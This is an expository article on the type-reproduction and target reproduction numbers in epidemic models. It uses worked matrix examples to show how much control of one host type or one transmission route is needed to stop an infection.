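# Type-reproduction and target reproduction numbers: how much control of one host class stops spread in all of them

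## Why R0 misjudges control aimed at one kind of host

In mathematical epidemiology, the type-reproduction number and the target reproduction number measure how much control is needed to stop an infection when control reaches only some of the hosts, or only some of the routes between them. Both grew out of the older and better-known basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population where nearly every other host can still catch the infection. The infection can spread if R0 is above 1, but if R0 is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and an introduced infection fades out.

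Heesterbeek (2002), in *A brief history of Ro and a recipe for its calculation*, traces R0 to demography and ecology, where it matured about fifty years earlier than in epidemiology. Kermack and McKendrick described an epidemic threshold in 1927 without naming R0. Estimates of R0 now exist for most well-studied diseases and differ widely. Van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, lists 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s, 4.5 for smallpox on the Indian subcontinent and about 1.5 for Ebola in Guinea in 2014.

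R0 is appealing largely because it gives a simple rule for control. Suppose R0 is 4, so that each case would infect four others. If three of those four are immune, each case infects only one other and the number of new cases holds steady; with any more immunity, it falls. In general, if a fraction p of the population is immune, each case causes (1 − p)R0 new ones, which is below 1 exactly when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0. For the three diseases above, the thresholds are 93%, 78% and 34%. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, credit the result to Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975.

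Treatment can also reduce transmission, by shortening the time for which a host is infectious. In the simplest models, the amount needed again depends on R0. Roberts (2007), in *The pluses and minuses of R0*, shows that the infection dies out once the rate of treatment exceeds R0 − 1 times the rate at which infected hosts would recover or die anyway. At that threshold, treatment removes a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the average infectious period. If a vaccine blocks only a fraction E of transmission, coverage has to reach (1 − 1/R0)/E. For measles at the Ghanaian value of R0, a vaccine with E of 90% would fall short even if everyone received it.

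As Fine and colleagues explain, the rule assumes that people mix at random and that immunity is distributed among them at random. In 1971, Fox and co-workers objected that real populations are too uneven for a simple threshold to guide public health. The rule remained in use, partly because the mathematics later developed for uneven populations kept R0 and the 1 − 1/R0 formula. But in an uneven population, the formula cannot be applied to one part of the population without controlling the rest.

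### Counting cases by type

A host type is a group of hosts that catch an infection and pass it on in similar ways. Types may be species, age groups, sexes or places. Hosts are classified by their condition at the moment of infection. In Roberts's model based on hepatitis B, some patients become long-term carriers, but they are not a separate type because they began as ordinary cases, and any infections they cause as carriers count towards the total for the original case. Children born as carriers are a second type because they were carriers from the start.

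With several types of host, a single average no longer describes how many cases of each type one case causes. The next-generation matrix K records these numbers separately. Its entry in row i and column j, written k_ij, is the average number of new type-i cases that one type-j case causes when nearly all hosts are uninfected. Column j therefore covers all the cases that a type-j case causes, and row i covers the type-i cases caused by a case of each type. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, match the usual forms of control to rows and columns of K. Making type-1 hosts harder to infect lowers the whole of row 1, and making infected type-1 hosts less infectious lowers the whole of column 1.

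In simple cases, an entry of K is a rate multiplied by a duration. A host that infects 0.3 type-1 hosts a day and stays infectious for four days gives an entry of 1.2 in row 1. For models with more stages of infection, van den Driessche gives a general method. One matrix, F, contains the rates at which new infections arise, and another, V, contains the rates at which infected hosts progress, recover or die. K is F multiplied by the inverse of V.

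It remains to get one number out of the table. The verbal definition of R0 speaks of the cases caused by a "typical" infected individual, and when types differ it is unclear who that is. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, settled the matter. One might take the type that causes the most new cases, but they show with an infection that passes back and forth between a host and an insect vector why this fails. To put numbers on their example, let one infected person infect 8 mosquitoes, and let one infected mosquito infect half a person on average. Neither 8 nor 0.5 describes the growth of the epidemic, because whichever number applies in one generation, the other applies in the next. Over two generations cases multiply by 8 × 0.5 = 4, so the average factor per generation is the square root of 4, which is 2. (The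 malaria researcher MacDonald had preferred to count from human case to human case, which gives 4. Diekmann and colleagues regarded that as looking two generations ahead.)

Their general definition extends this averaging to any number of types. R0 is the factor by which the total number of cases grows per generation in the long run, when K is applied repeatedly to some starting mix of cases. This factor is the limit of ‖K^m‖^(1/m) as the number of generations m increases, where ‖K^m‖ measures the size of the matrix K^m. The limit is called the spectral radius of K and, because K has no negative entries, it is also the largest eigenvalue of K. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which there is some mix of types such that, if the present cases come in that mix, the next generation has the same proportions and is λ times as large. After the first few generations the mix settles, each generation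 is R0 times the one before, and the "typical" case is a case drawn from the settled mix. If infection starting in any type can eventually reach every other, it makes no difference where the outbreak began.

### A two-type example

Here is a matrix for two host types. The numbers are illustrative and describe no particular disease.

| | From one type-1 case | From one type-2 case |
|---|---|---|
| New type-1 cases | k11 = 1.2 | k12 = 0.8 |
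| New type-2 cases | k21 = 0.6 | k22 = 0.5 |

A type-1 case causes 1.8 new cases in total, and a type-2 case causes 1.3. An outbreak that starts with one type-1 case runs as follows, on average.

| Generation | Type 1 | Type 2 | Total | Growth on previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.02 | 2.94 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 1.66 | 4.78 | 1.63 |
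| 4 | 5.07 | 2.70 | 7.78 | 1.63 |

If the first case had been of type 2, the growth factors would have been 1.30, 1.61, 1.63 and 1.63. Both outbreaks settle at the same growth factor, R0, and the same mix, about 65% type 1 and 35% type 2. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix solve λ² − (k11 + k22)λ + (k11k22 − k12k21) = 0, which here is λ² − 1.7λ + 0.12 = 0. The larger solution is R0 = 1.626. The average of 1.8 and 1.3, weighted by the settled mix, gives the same number.

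Suppose control removes a fraction c of all transmission, whichever types are involved. Every entry of K is then multiplied by 1 − c. After m generations the number of cases is (1 − c)^m times what it would have been, so the growth factor is (1 − c)R0, which falls below 1 when c exceeds 1 − 1/R0. The old rule therefore holds for any number of types. In the example the threshold is 1 − 1/1.626, or 38.5%. At that threshold a type-1 case still causes 1.11 new cases and a type-2 case causes 0.80, and the average over the settled mix is 1.

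This result applies to small numbers of cases in an otherwise uninfected population. An established infection can sometimes persist even when R0 is below 1, and Roberts describes four mechanisms that allow this, including one in which recovered hosts catch the infection more easily the second time. The example leaves out such effects.

A health agency that can reach only type 1 might protect 38.5% of those hosts, the figure calculated from R0, and expect the outbreak to stop. This reduces only the entries in row 1, so k11 and k12 fall to 0.738 and 0.492, while k21 and k22 stay at 0.6 and 0.5. The equation becomes λ² − 1.238λ + 0.074 = 0, which gives a growth factor of 1.18. Because this is above 1, the outbreak will keep growing as long as nothing else changes, though much more slowly than before. Over ten generations cases multiply by about 5, compared with about 129 without control.

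The first two generations after the cut show why. In an outbreak that had already settled into a steady mix of type-1 and type-2 cases, the first generation has as many new type-1 cases as the one before, as the rule predicts. Type-2 cases, which the control doesn't target, rise by the full 63%. In the second generation, those extra type-2 cases infect type-1 hosts, so type-1 cases rise by about 16% even though the protection works as well as before. The cut calculated from R0 would be the right size only if type 2's contribution to new infections fell at the same time.

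Protecting 38.5% of type 1 uses fewer doses than protecting 38.5% of everyone. To compare equal supplies, suppose the two types are equally numerous and type 1 gets all the doses that the uniform programme would have used. These doses protect 77% of type 1, which lowers the growth factor to 0.74, and the infection dies out. The 38.5% calculated from R0 is therefore too low as the share of type 1 to protect, but using it to set the total supply provides more doses than needed when they all go to type 1.

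Fine and colleagues describe a case with only the second error. In their population, each high-risk case infects five high-risk people, each low-risk case infects one low-risk person, and the groups do not infect each other. R0 is 5, so the rule gives a target of 80% coverage. Vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone could in theory prevent outbreaks, and this takes fewer people than vaccinating 80% of the whole population. The 80% figure is right for the high-risk group only because no infection crosses between the groups. When infection does cross, the share of the high-risk group that needs protection is higher than R0 indicates.

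R0 indicates how much control is needed when control is aimed at all hosts regardless of type, as Shuai and colleagues specify. It becomes unreliable when control is uneven across types, not simply because there is more than one type. *Understanding the Role of Environmental Transmission on COVID-19 Herd Immunity*, which models infection through direct contact and through contaminated surroundings, is therefore wrong to claim that R0 underestimates the control required whenever an infection has more than one type of host.

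The same is true in the mosquito example, where R0 was 2 and the rule gives a cut of one half. Halving transmission in both directions turns 8 × 0.5 into 4 × 0.25, which is 1, and the infection stops growing. Halving it in only one direction leaves a product of 2, and cases still multiply by about 1.41 per generation.

Increasing control of one host type may not stop the spread either. Roberts considers a sexually transmitted infection among men, a high-risk group of women and a second group of women, with transmission only between the sexes. If a fraction v of the high-risk women is protected, the growth factor becomes √((1 − v)A + B), where A is the two-generation factor for infection passing between men and high-risk women, and B is the corresponding factor for men and the other women. Protection reduces only the first term, so if B is above 1, the infection keeps spreading even when every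 high-risk woman is protected.

An agency cannot tell from R0 alone which of these situations it is in, because R0 depends on A and B only through their sum. R0 also leaves open how large the cut must be when only one type can be targeted, and whether any cut to that type is large enough. In *A new method for estimating the effort required*, Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003) answered both questions with the type-reproduction number.

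## The type-reproduction number, 2003 to 2007

If control can reach only type-1 hosts, it helps to track only type-1 cases and ask whether each one replaces itself. Roberts and Heesterbeek did this in 2003. Their type-reproduction number for type 1, T1, is the average number of type-1 cases that one type-1 case causes, either directly or through chains of infection that pass only through other types. Like R0, T1 applies when nearly all hosts are uninfected.

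A chain ends when it first returns to type 1. Any cases that the new type-1 case causes, directly or indirectly, belong to its own count. Without this rule, the count in a growing outbreak would have no limit, because it would include every later type-1 case descended from the first.

### Adding up the chains

In the example matrix, one type-1 case directly causes k11 = 1.2 type-1 cases. It also causes k21 = 0.6 type-2 cases, each of which causes k12 = 0.8 type-1 cases, so this route adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The infection can also pass between type-2 hosts before it returns to type 1, and each extra step multiplies the contribution by k22 = 0.5.

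| Route from one type-1 case back to type 1 | Product | Average number of type-1 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | k11 | 1.20 |
| Through one type-2 case | k21k12 | 0.48 |
| Through two type-2 cases in a row | k21k22k12 | 0.24 |
| Through three | k21k22²k12 | 0.12 |
| Through four or more | | 0.12 |
| All routes | T1 | 2.16 |

In symbols, T1 = k11 + k12k21(1 + k22 + k22² + …). The sum in brackets counts one type-2 case together with all the cases that descend from it without leaving type 2. If k22 is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − k22), which gives

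T1 = k11 + k12k21/(1 − k22).

Every chain ends with the infection of a type-1 host, so protecting a fraction c of those hosts multiplies every product in the table by 1 − c. T1 becomes (1 − c)T1, and spread stops when this is below 1, which requires c to exceed 1 − 1/T1. In the example, T1 is 2.16, so more than 53.7% of type-1 hosts must be protected.

The result agrees with a direct calculation. A 53.7% cut lowers k11 and k12 to 0.556 and 0.370 and leaves the second row at 0.6 and 0.5. The growth equation becomes λ² − 1.056λ + 0.056 = 0, and its larger solution, the growth factor, is 1. The 38.5% cut calculated from R0 left a growth factor of 1.18.

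R0, which was 1.63, measures growth per generation. T1 is larger, but it covers chains of infection that take different numbers of generations to return to type 1, 1.9 on average. Its higher value therefore does not mean that type-1 cases multiply faster than the rest. T1 gives the amount of control of type 1 needed to stop spread, but it cannot replace R0 as a measure of speed.

A percentage of type 1 must be converted to a percentage of the whole population before it can be compared with uniform control. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, a study of how contacts differ between social groups, does this by multiplying 1 − 1/T for each group by the group's share of the population. If the two types in the example are equally numerous, protecting 53.7% of type 1 means protecting 26.9% of all hosts, while uniform control requires 38.5%. If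 type 1 made up more than about 72% of the population and the matrix stayed the same, uniform control would need fewer doses.

### More than two types

With many types, the chains can wander through the other types in any order before they return, and a matrix does the adding up. Split K into four parts. The entry k11 stands alone. The rest of row 1, written r, contains the type-1 cases that each other type causes. The rest of column 1, written s, contains the cases that a type-1 case causes in each other type. The remaining square block, D, covers all infection among the other types. Then

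T1 = k11 + r(I − D)⁻¹s,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse (I − D)⁻¹ equals I + D + D² + …, so it plays the part that 1/(1 − k22) played before. Reading from the right, the type-1 case infects other types (s), the infection circulates among them for any number of steps, and it then returns to type 1 (r).

*Structure of epidemic models*, a review with a view to applications in economics, gives the same quantity without splitting the matrix, as T = eᵀK[I − (I − P)K]⁻¹e. The column vector e has 1 in the first place and zeros below. The only non-zero entry of the matrix P is a 1 in the top left corner, so (I − P)K is K with its first row set to zero. Setting this row to zero excludes chains of infection that pass through type 1 at an intermediate step.

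The method also works when control reaches several types. *A Scoping Review of Mathematical Models*, which covers models of dogs' role in spreading Chagas disease, describes the quantity for a chosen subset of hosts as the average number of cases in the subset that a case in the subset produces. If the subset contains several types, k11, r and s become blocks of the matrix, and k11 + r(I − D)⁻¹s becomes a smaller matrix, M, with one row and one column for each controlled type. M is a next-generation matrix for the controlled types alone, but it still includes infections that pass through the uncontrolled types. T is the largest eigenvalue of M. When control reaches every type, M is K and T is R0.

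In Roberts's model of a sexually transmitted infection, R0 is the square root of A + B, where A represents infection passing between men and high-risk women, and B represents infection passing between men and the other women. For control of high-risk women alone, T is A/(1 − B). The table below uses made-up values of A and B to compare two populations with the same R0.

| Whom control reaches | Cut needed when A = 1.5, B = 0.5 | Cut needed when A = 0.5, B = 1.5 |
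|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 29% | 29% |
| All women | 50% | 50% |
| Men only | 50% | 50% |
| High-risk women only | 67% | No cut is enough |
| Other women only | No cut is enough | 67% |

R0 is 1.41 in both populations, so it can't be used on its own to predict that a programme for high-risk women would succeed in one at 67% coverage and fail in the other at any coverage.

When control targets men, infection always takes two generations to return to them, so T equals R0 squared, or 2. In the mosquito example T is 4, so control of people alone must cut transmission to them by 75%. Roberts points out that counting from mosquito to mosquito gives the same T.

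Treatment follows the same pattern as in a population with one type. Roberts shows that treating high-risk women eliminates the infection when the treatment rate exceeds T − 1 times the rate at which those women would stop being infectious without treatment. With A = 1.5 and B = 0.5, T is 3, so the treatment rate must be more than twice that rate, which shortens the average infectious period to less than a third of its untreated length.

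### Why T1 and R0 cross 1 together

The control rule works only if pushing T1 below 1 also pushes the overall growth factor below 1. Roberts and Heesterbeek showed that it does, provided that infection among the other types dies out by itself. In the notation above, this existence condition is that the spectral radius of D is below 1.

A proof uses a standard way of simplifying a matrix by blocks. A number λ is an eigenvalue of K exactly when the determinant of λI − K is zero. Take λ to be 1 or more. Because the spectral radius of D is below 1, the matrix λI − D has an inverse, and the determinant splits into two factors:

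det(λI − K) = det(λI − D) × g(λ), where g(λ) = λ − k11 − r(λI − D)⁻¹s.

The function g(λ) is the Schur complement of the block λI − D. Because the factor det(λI − D) is never zero for λ ≥ 1, the eigenvalues of K in that range are exactly the zeros of g(λ).

The Schur complement of λI − K is g(λ) = λ − k11 − r(λI − D)⁻¹s. At λ = 1 it equals 1 − k11 − r(I − D)⁻¹s, which is 1 − T1. As λ increases, the inverse (λI − D)⁻¹ = I/λ + D/λ² + D²/λ³ + … shrinks, so g(λ) rises steadily and eventually becomes positive.

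If T1 is above 1, g starts below zero and crosses zero at a single λ greater than 1, which is the largest eigenvalue, R0. If T1 is exactly 1, the crossing is at λ = 1, and R0 is 1. If T1 is below 1, g is positive from the start, so K has no eigenvalue of 1 or more. R0 is then below 1, because the spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries is itself an eigenvalue. R0 therefore exceeds 1 exactly when T1 does.

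The proof also shows why T1 was larger than R0 in the example. When R0 is 1 or more, setting g(R0) to zero gives R0 = k11 + r(R0I − D)⁻¹s. This is the formula for T1 with R0I in place of I, which divides a chain's contribution by R0 for each case of another type in the chain. In the example, the direct route still contributes 1.2, but the routes through type 2 contribute 0.43 instead of 0.96, so R0 is 1.63. R0 discounts long chains because they take more generations, while T1 counts them in full because a type-1 case that arrives late still has to be prevented.

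As a result, T1 is never below R0 while the infection is spreading. Shuai and colleagues prove that it is strictly larger whenever infection in any type can eventually reach every other type. Controlling a single type therefore always requires a larger reduction in that type than uniform control would.

With several controlled types, g(λ) is a matrix, and the single-crossing argument no longer applies directly. Shuai and colleagues instead apply M to the numbers of new cases in the controlled types once the outbreak has reached its settled mix. If R0 is below 1, M reduces each of these numbers, so by a theorem of Collatz the largest eigenvalue of M, which is T, is below 1. If R0 is above 1, M increases them all and T is above 1.

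### When no amount of control is enough

In the example, controlling type 2 alone fails the existence condition, because the remaining block D is the single number k11 = 1.2. Even if no type-2 host could catch the infection, type-1 cases would keep multiplying by 1.2 each generation. T2 does not exist because the sum of new type-2 cases over all chains from one type-2 case grows without limit. That case leads to 0.48 new type-2 cases through one type-1 case, 0.576 through two, 0.691 through three, and so on.

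The condition needs its own check before anyone uses the number, because the formula gives an answer even when the condition fails. Here the answer is 0.5 + 0.48/(1 − 1.2) = −1.9, which is plainly wrong, but in other cases it can look reasonable. If k11 were 3, k22 were 1.5 and the product k12k21 were 0.1, the formula would give a T1 of 2.8, implying a cut of 64%, while type 2 by itself would keep the infection growing by half in each generation.

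R0 does not indicate when the limit is near. The next table shows the effect of raising k22, the number of type-2 cases that a type-2 case causes, while the other three entries of the example matrix stay fixed.

| k22 | R0 | Cut needed in both types | T1 | Cut needed in type 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.63 | 38.5% | 2.16 | 53.7% |
| 0.80 | 1.72 | 41.9% | 3.60 | 72.2% |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 43.1% | 6.00 | 83.3% |
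| 0.99 | 1.80 | 44.3% | 49.2 | 98.0% |
| 1.10 | 1.84 | 45.8% | Does not exist | No cut is enough |

Between the first line and the last, R0 rises by 13% and the uniform cut by seven percentage points, but elimination through control of type 1 alone goes from feasible to impossible. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of k22 matters little when k22 is 0.5, but when it is near 0.9, an error of that size could mean that the programme cannot work.

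However, an agency may not have to measure every entry of K. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* points out that a reproduction number estimated in one host species is a type-reproduction number if it counts infections that arrived through the other species along with direct ones. The agency can use such an estimate as T in 1 − 1/T, as long as the existence condition holds.

If the condition fails, the estimate should keep rising as the observation period lengthens, because more of the returning chains fall within it. With k22 = 1.1, following the chains for ten generations instead of five raises the estimate from 3.4 to 7.7, whereas with k22 = 0.5 it rises only from 2.10 to 2.16. The cattle and badger study notes that some published estimates for badgers did increase with the period of observation, which would be consistent with cattle sustaining the infection by themselves.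 The increase doesn't prove this, since an estimate can also rise for other reasons, such as changes in transmission during the study.

Controlling the type is still useful when the condition fails. In the original example, complete protection of type 2 lowers the growth factor from 1.63 to 1.2, so over ten generations cases multiply by about 6 instead of 129. This slows the outbreak and prevents many infections, but it cannot end the outbreak.

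### Reservoirs

Roberts and Heesterbeek saw the existence condition as a way to identify reservoirs of infection. If infection persists among the other types when type 1 no longer takes part in transmission, those types contain a reservoir with respect to type 1. In the example, type 1 is a reservoir with respect to type 2 because k11 is above 1, but the reverse is not true because k22 is only 0.5. An agency that can target only one type should therefore target type 1.

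Ecologists had been working towards their own definition of a reservoir. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* starts from a target population, the one people want to protect, such as humans or livestock. Other populations with a direct or indirect epidemiological link to it are its possible reservoirs. A population that can keep the infection going indefinitely is a maintenance population. Several populations that can do this together, but not alone, form a maintenance community.

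Roberts's example of a sexually transmitted infection includes a maintenance community of this sort. Neither men nor the women outside the high-risk group can sustain the infection alone, but together they can if B is above 1. The diagonal entries of K for these two groups are both zero, so checking them one by one would miss the reservoir. The check has to use the spectral radius of the whole block D.

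*Who acquires infection from whom and how*, a review of infections with several hosts, uses the term "maintenance host" only for a species whose own reproduction number exceeds 1. Transmission between uncontrolled species may sustain an infection even if none of them is a maintenance host. The common rule of thumb of checking for maintenance hosts among the uncontrolled species may therefore not be enough to show that a control programme can succeed.

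The two approaches to reservoirs also differ in how they treat chance. The ecological definition depends on population size, because below a critical community size the infection eventually dies out by chance, even if each case at first causes more than one other. K describes average growth from a few cases and leaves chance out. A small herd might therefore fail the existence condition, because infection can grow within it, but be unable to sustain the infection for years. Failure of the condition shows that an outbreak can grow outside the controlled type, but whether it then persists depends on the numbers of hosts, births and new arrivals.

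### Tuberculosis in linked possum populations

Roberts and Heesterbeek applied their method to bovine tuberculosis in brushtail possums, which can pass the disease to livestock in New Zealand. The year before, *The metapopulation dynamics of an infectious disease* (Fulford, Roberts and Heesterbeek, 2002) had modelled possums of two age classes that live in separate patches of habitat and move between them as they mature. R0 was little help in deciding where to apply control. It was similar for the linked patches and for a model with no patches, although the spatial arrangement was crucial to the design of the operation in all three control scenarios considered.

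With two patches there are four host types, and Shuai and colleagues set out the matrix as follows.

| | Juvenile, patch 1 | Adult, patch 1 | Juvenile, patch 2 | Adult, patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New juvenile cases, patch 1 | k11 | k12 | k13 | 0 |
| New adult cases, patch 1 | k21 | k22 | k23 | 0 |
| New juvenile cases, patch 2 | k31 | 0 | k33 | k34 |
| New adult cases, patch 2 | k41 | 0 | k43 | k44 |

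The zeros arise because adults stay in their patch. A possum that catches the infection as a juvenile may carry it to the other patch, grow up there and infect both age groups. All these infections count in the juvenile's column.

Suppose a control team works only in patch 1 but can reach both age groups there. The uncontrolled block D is then the lower right quarter of the table, and the existence condition is that infection would die out in patch 2 if nothing came back from patch 1. If this holds, the matrix M for patch 1 is the upper left quarter with an addition to its first column. Let J be the average number of juvenile cases that one infected juvenile from patch 1 causes in patch 2, including all onward infection there, before the infection returns. M has k11 + k13J and k21 + k23J in the first column, and k12 and k22 in the second. Only the juvenile column changes, because only juveniles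 carry the infection between patches.

As an invented example, with numbers that are not estimates for possums, suppose the two patches are identical. An infected juvenile causes 0.3 juvenile and 0.4 adult cases in its own patch, and 0.2 of each in the other. An infected adult causes 0.4 juvenile and 0.6 adult cases, all in its own patch. An isolated patch has a growth factor of 0.88, so infection would die out there, but movement between the patches raises R0 to 1.04. J is 1.33 and T for patch 1 is 1.10, so a 9% cut in patch 1 would eliminate the infection from both patches.

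If an infected adult causes 0.8 adult cases instead of 0.6, R0 rises only to 1.16, but each patch can now sustain the infection alone, with a growth factor of 1.02. Control in patch 1 alone can therefore no longer stop the spread, however thorough it is. The team could still target one age group in both patches, which would need a 22% cut for adults or a 41% cut for juveniles. Either would work because neither age group can sustain the infection without the other. A 14% cut in all animals in both patches would also work.

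All of these figures would be too optimistic if another species kept the infection going. Such a species adds rows and columns to K, and the existence condition has to include them. Feral ferrets may be such a species in New Zealand, where infection is highly prevalent among them in some areas. *Disease transmission between and within species, and the implications for disease control* reports a large field experiment designed to measure transmission between species, partly because ferrets might act as a reservoir for livestock as possums do. If ferrets could sustain the infection and pass it to possums, no possum programme would eliminate it, even though a table with only possums might give a modest T.

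### Protecting hosts and making cases less infectious

So far control has meant preventing infection in the chosen type. Heesterbeek and Roberts (2007), in *The type-reproduction number T in models for infectious disease control*, extended the method and distinguished two kinds of control. S-control, such as vaccination, makes susceptible hosts harder to infect. I-control, such as isolation or treatment, makes infected hosts pass on less infection or remain infectious for a shorter time. S-control of type 1 reduces row 1 of K, and I-control of type 1 reduces column 1.

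S-control and I-control change different entries, but the same percentage is enough for either. Every chain in T1 begins with an infection caused by a type-1 host and ends with the infection of a type-1 host. I-control reduces the first step by a fraction c, and S-control reduces the last step by the same fraction. Either way, T1 becomes (1 − c)T1, so the threshold is 1 − 1/T1. Neither measure changes D, so switching from one to the other does not help if the existence condition fails.

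Equal cuts through S-control and I-control give the same growth factor, even away from the threshold. For two types, the growth equation depends on k12 and k21 only through their product. S-control reduces k12, I-control reduces k21, and both reduce k11, so equal cuts lead to the same equation.

In the example, a 60% cut of either kind brings T1 down to 0.864, so the infection dies out. The total number of cases before then can still differ a good deal, depending on where the infection came in.

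| First case | Average total cases with 60% S-control | Average total cases with 60% I-control |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 16.2 | 10.9 |
| Type 2 | 12.4 | 19.4 |

If the first case is of type 1, I-control immediately prevents many of the infections that case would have caused in type 2, whereas S-control prevents none of them. If the first case is of type 2, S-control immediately protects type-1 hosts from it, whereas I-control has no effect until a type-1 host is infected. The threshold therefore can't be used to determine which kind of measure prevents more cases from a given source.

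When an agency uses both kinds of control together, each chain's contribution to T1 is reduced twice, once at the start of the chain and once at the end. This includes the direct chain, because its single step involves both a type-1 host passing on infection and a type-1 host receiving it. If the two cuts are fractions c_S and c_I, T1 becomes (1 − c_S)(1 − c_I)T1. In the example, (1 − c_S)(1 − c_I) must be below 1/2.16, or 0.463, to stop spread.

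Two cuts of 32% are enough, because 0.68 × 0.68 is 0.462. If a vaccination campaign achieves only 40%, isolation has to cut the remainder by 23%. The percentages can't simply be added. Two cuts of 27% add up to 54%, just over the threshold for a single measure, but together they reduce T1 only to 1.15.

### Coverage and efficacy

Control measures miss some hosts and don't fully protect those they reach. The earlier rule for an imperfect vaccine still applies, with T1 in place of R0. To stop spread, coverage of type 1 multiplied by efficacy (the fraction by which the measure lowers a host's risk of infection) must exceed 1 − 1/T1.

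In the example, a measure with 90% efficacy needs 60% coverage. The required coverage rises to 77% at 70% efficacy and 90% at 60% efficacy. At 50% efficacy it would be 107%, so the measure fails even if every type-1 host receives it. T1 then falls to 1.08, and cases still grow by about 4% per generation. This is a second way that control of one type can fall short, and it does not involve a reservoir. A more effective measure, or an additional one, would solve the problem.

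Uniform control also requires a minimum efficacy, but a lower one. When both types receive the same control, 50% efficacy is enough, because the required cut is 38.5%, which 77% coverage achieves. The same product can therefore be good enough for a general programme but too weak for one that targets a single type, even if that type is the right one to target.

While cases are few, the threshold is the same whether the measure protects half the hosts completely or gives every host half protection, provided that hosts who catch the infection despite protection are as infectious as others. Often they are not, since some vaccines make such infections less contagious and so act as both S-control and I-control. The rule for multiplying two cuts must then be applied with care, because it assumes that protected and unprotected hosts, once infected, are equally likely to receive the second measure.

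Suppose two measures, one of each kind, have 50% efficacy and each covers 64% of type 1, so that each alone cuts transmission through type 1 by 32%. If an agency assigns them independently, T1 falls slightly below 1, which is just enough to stop the spread. If the same 64% of hosts receive both, the other 36% have no protection. Transmission through type 1 then falls to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52 of its original level, and T1 is 1.12. The infection keeps spreading until coverage of the combined package reaches about 72%. Giving the two measures to different hosts would achieve more than giving both to the hosts who are easiest to reach.

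## The target reproduction number, 2013 to 2015: controlling one route between types

The type-reproduction number applies to measures that change a whole row or column of K. For example, a vaccine for pigs against Nipah virus would protect them from every source of infection, including other pigs, people and fruit that bats have contaminated. Other measures affect only some routes of infection. Keeping pigs in small, separate groups reduces only transmission from pig to pig, which is a single entry of K. Keeping children away from contaminated water during a cholera outbreak leaves their other routes of infection open. Travel restrictions reduce transmission between groups of people but not within them.

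Shuai and colleagues introduced the target reproduction number in 2013 for measures like these. It gives the cut needed when control applies to any chosen set of entries of K.

### Counting uses of a route

Let S be the set of entries that a measure reduces. (S stands for "set" here and has nothing to do with S-control.) The matrix K_S keeps those entries of K and has zeros everywhere else, so K − K_S contains the routes that the measure leaves alone. The target reproduction number is

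T_S = ρ(K_S(I − K + K_S)⁻¹),

where ρ is the spectral radius. The existence condition is that ρ(K − K_S) is below 1, which means that the infection would die out by itself if the measure blocked the targeted routes completely.

As in the formula for T1, the inverse accounts for any number of steps along untargeted routes, and multiplying by K_S adds one step along a targeted route. T_S is therefore the factor by which infections grow from one use of a targeted route to the next. If S is the whole of row 1, every infection of a type-1 host uses a targeted route, and T_S equals T1. If S contains every entry of K, T_S equals R0.

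When S is a single entry k_ij, the usual notation is T_ij. Take the example matrix from the earlier sections, with k11 = 1.2, k12 = 0.8, k21 = 0.6 and k22 = 0.5, and suppose that a measure reduces only transmission among type-1 hosts. A type-1 case directly causes 1.2 type-1 cases. It also leads to 0.96 type-1 cases through type 2, and each of these directly causes another 1.2 and leads to another 0.96 through type 2. The number of direct infections that follow from one type-1 case, counting each chain only until it first uses the direct route, is

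T11 = 1.2(1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + …) = 1.2/(1 − 0.96) = 30.

The required cut is 1 − 1/30, or 96.7%. It is so large because a type-1 case almost replaces itself through type 2 alone. The direct route can add only 0.04 cases before the total reaches 1, so k11 has to fall from 1.2 to 0.04.

T11 is also very sensitive to errors in the other entries. If k22 were 0.52 instead of 0.5, a type-1 case would fully replace itself through type 2, and no cut in k11 would be enough. The same change would raise T1 only from 2.16 to 2.20.

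### From paths to cycles

K can be drawn as a network, with an arrow from each type to every type it infects. The arrow from type j to type i has weight k_ij, and a path's weight is the product of its arrows' weights. Shuai and colleagues show that T_ij is the total weight of all closed paths that use the arrow from j to i exactly once, as their last step. For T11, the shortest such path is the arrow from type 1 to itself, with weight 1.2. The next shortest goes from type 1 to type 2, back to type 1, and then along the arrow from type 1 to itself, with weight 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.576.

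There are infinitely many of these paths. Moon, Shuai and van den Driessche (2014), in *Walks and cycles on a digraph with application to population dynamics*, replaced the infinite sum with a formula that uses only cycles, which are closed paths that visit no type twice. The example has three cycles: type 1 to itself (weight 1.2), type 2 to itself (0.5), and type 1 to type 2 and back (0.48).

The formula comes from the determinant of I − K, which is zero when the growth factor is 1. This determinant can be written as a sum over sets of cycles that have no type in common. Each set contributes the product of its weights, with a minus sign if it contains an odd number of cycles, and the empty set contributes 1. In the example the sum is

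1 − 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.48 + (1.2 × 0.5) = −0.58.

Dividing k11 by some number T changes only the two terms that contain the cycle from type 1 to itself, −1.2 and +0.6. The sum becomes 0.02 − 0.6/T, which is zero when T is 30. For any single entry, the required T is the sum of the terms that contain its arrow, with the sign reversed, divided by the sum of the other terms. T1 is calculated the same way, except that the numerator includes all terms that involve type 1, which gives 1.08/0.5 = 2.16.

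Another way to calculate T_S is to define the types more finely. Shuai and colleagues note that a target reproduction number might be rewritten as a type-reproduction number for a larger matrix. In the example, dividing type-1 cases into those infected by type 1 and those infected by type 2 gives the entry k11 its own row. The type-reproduction number for the first group is again 30.

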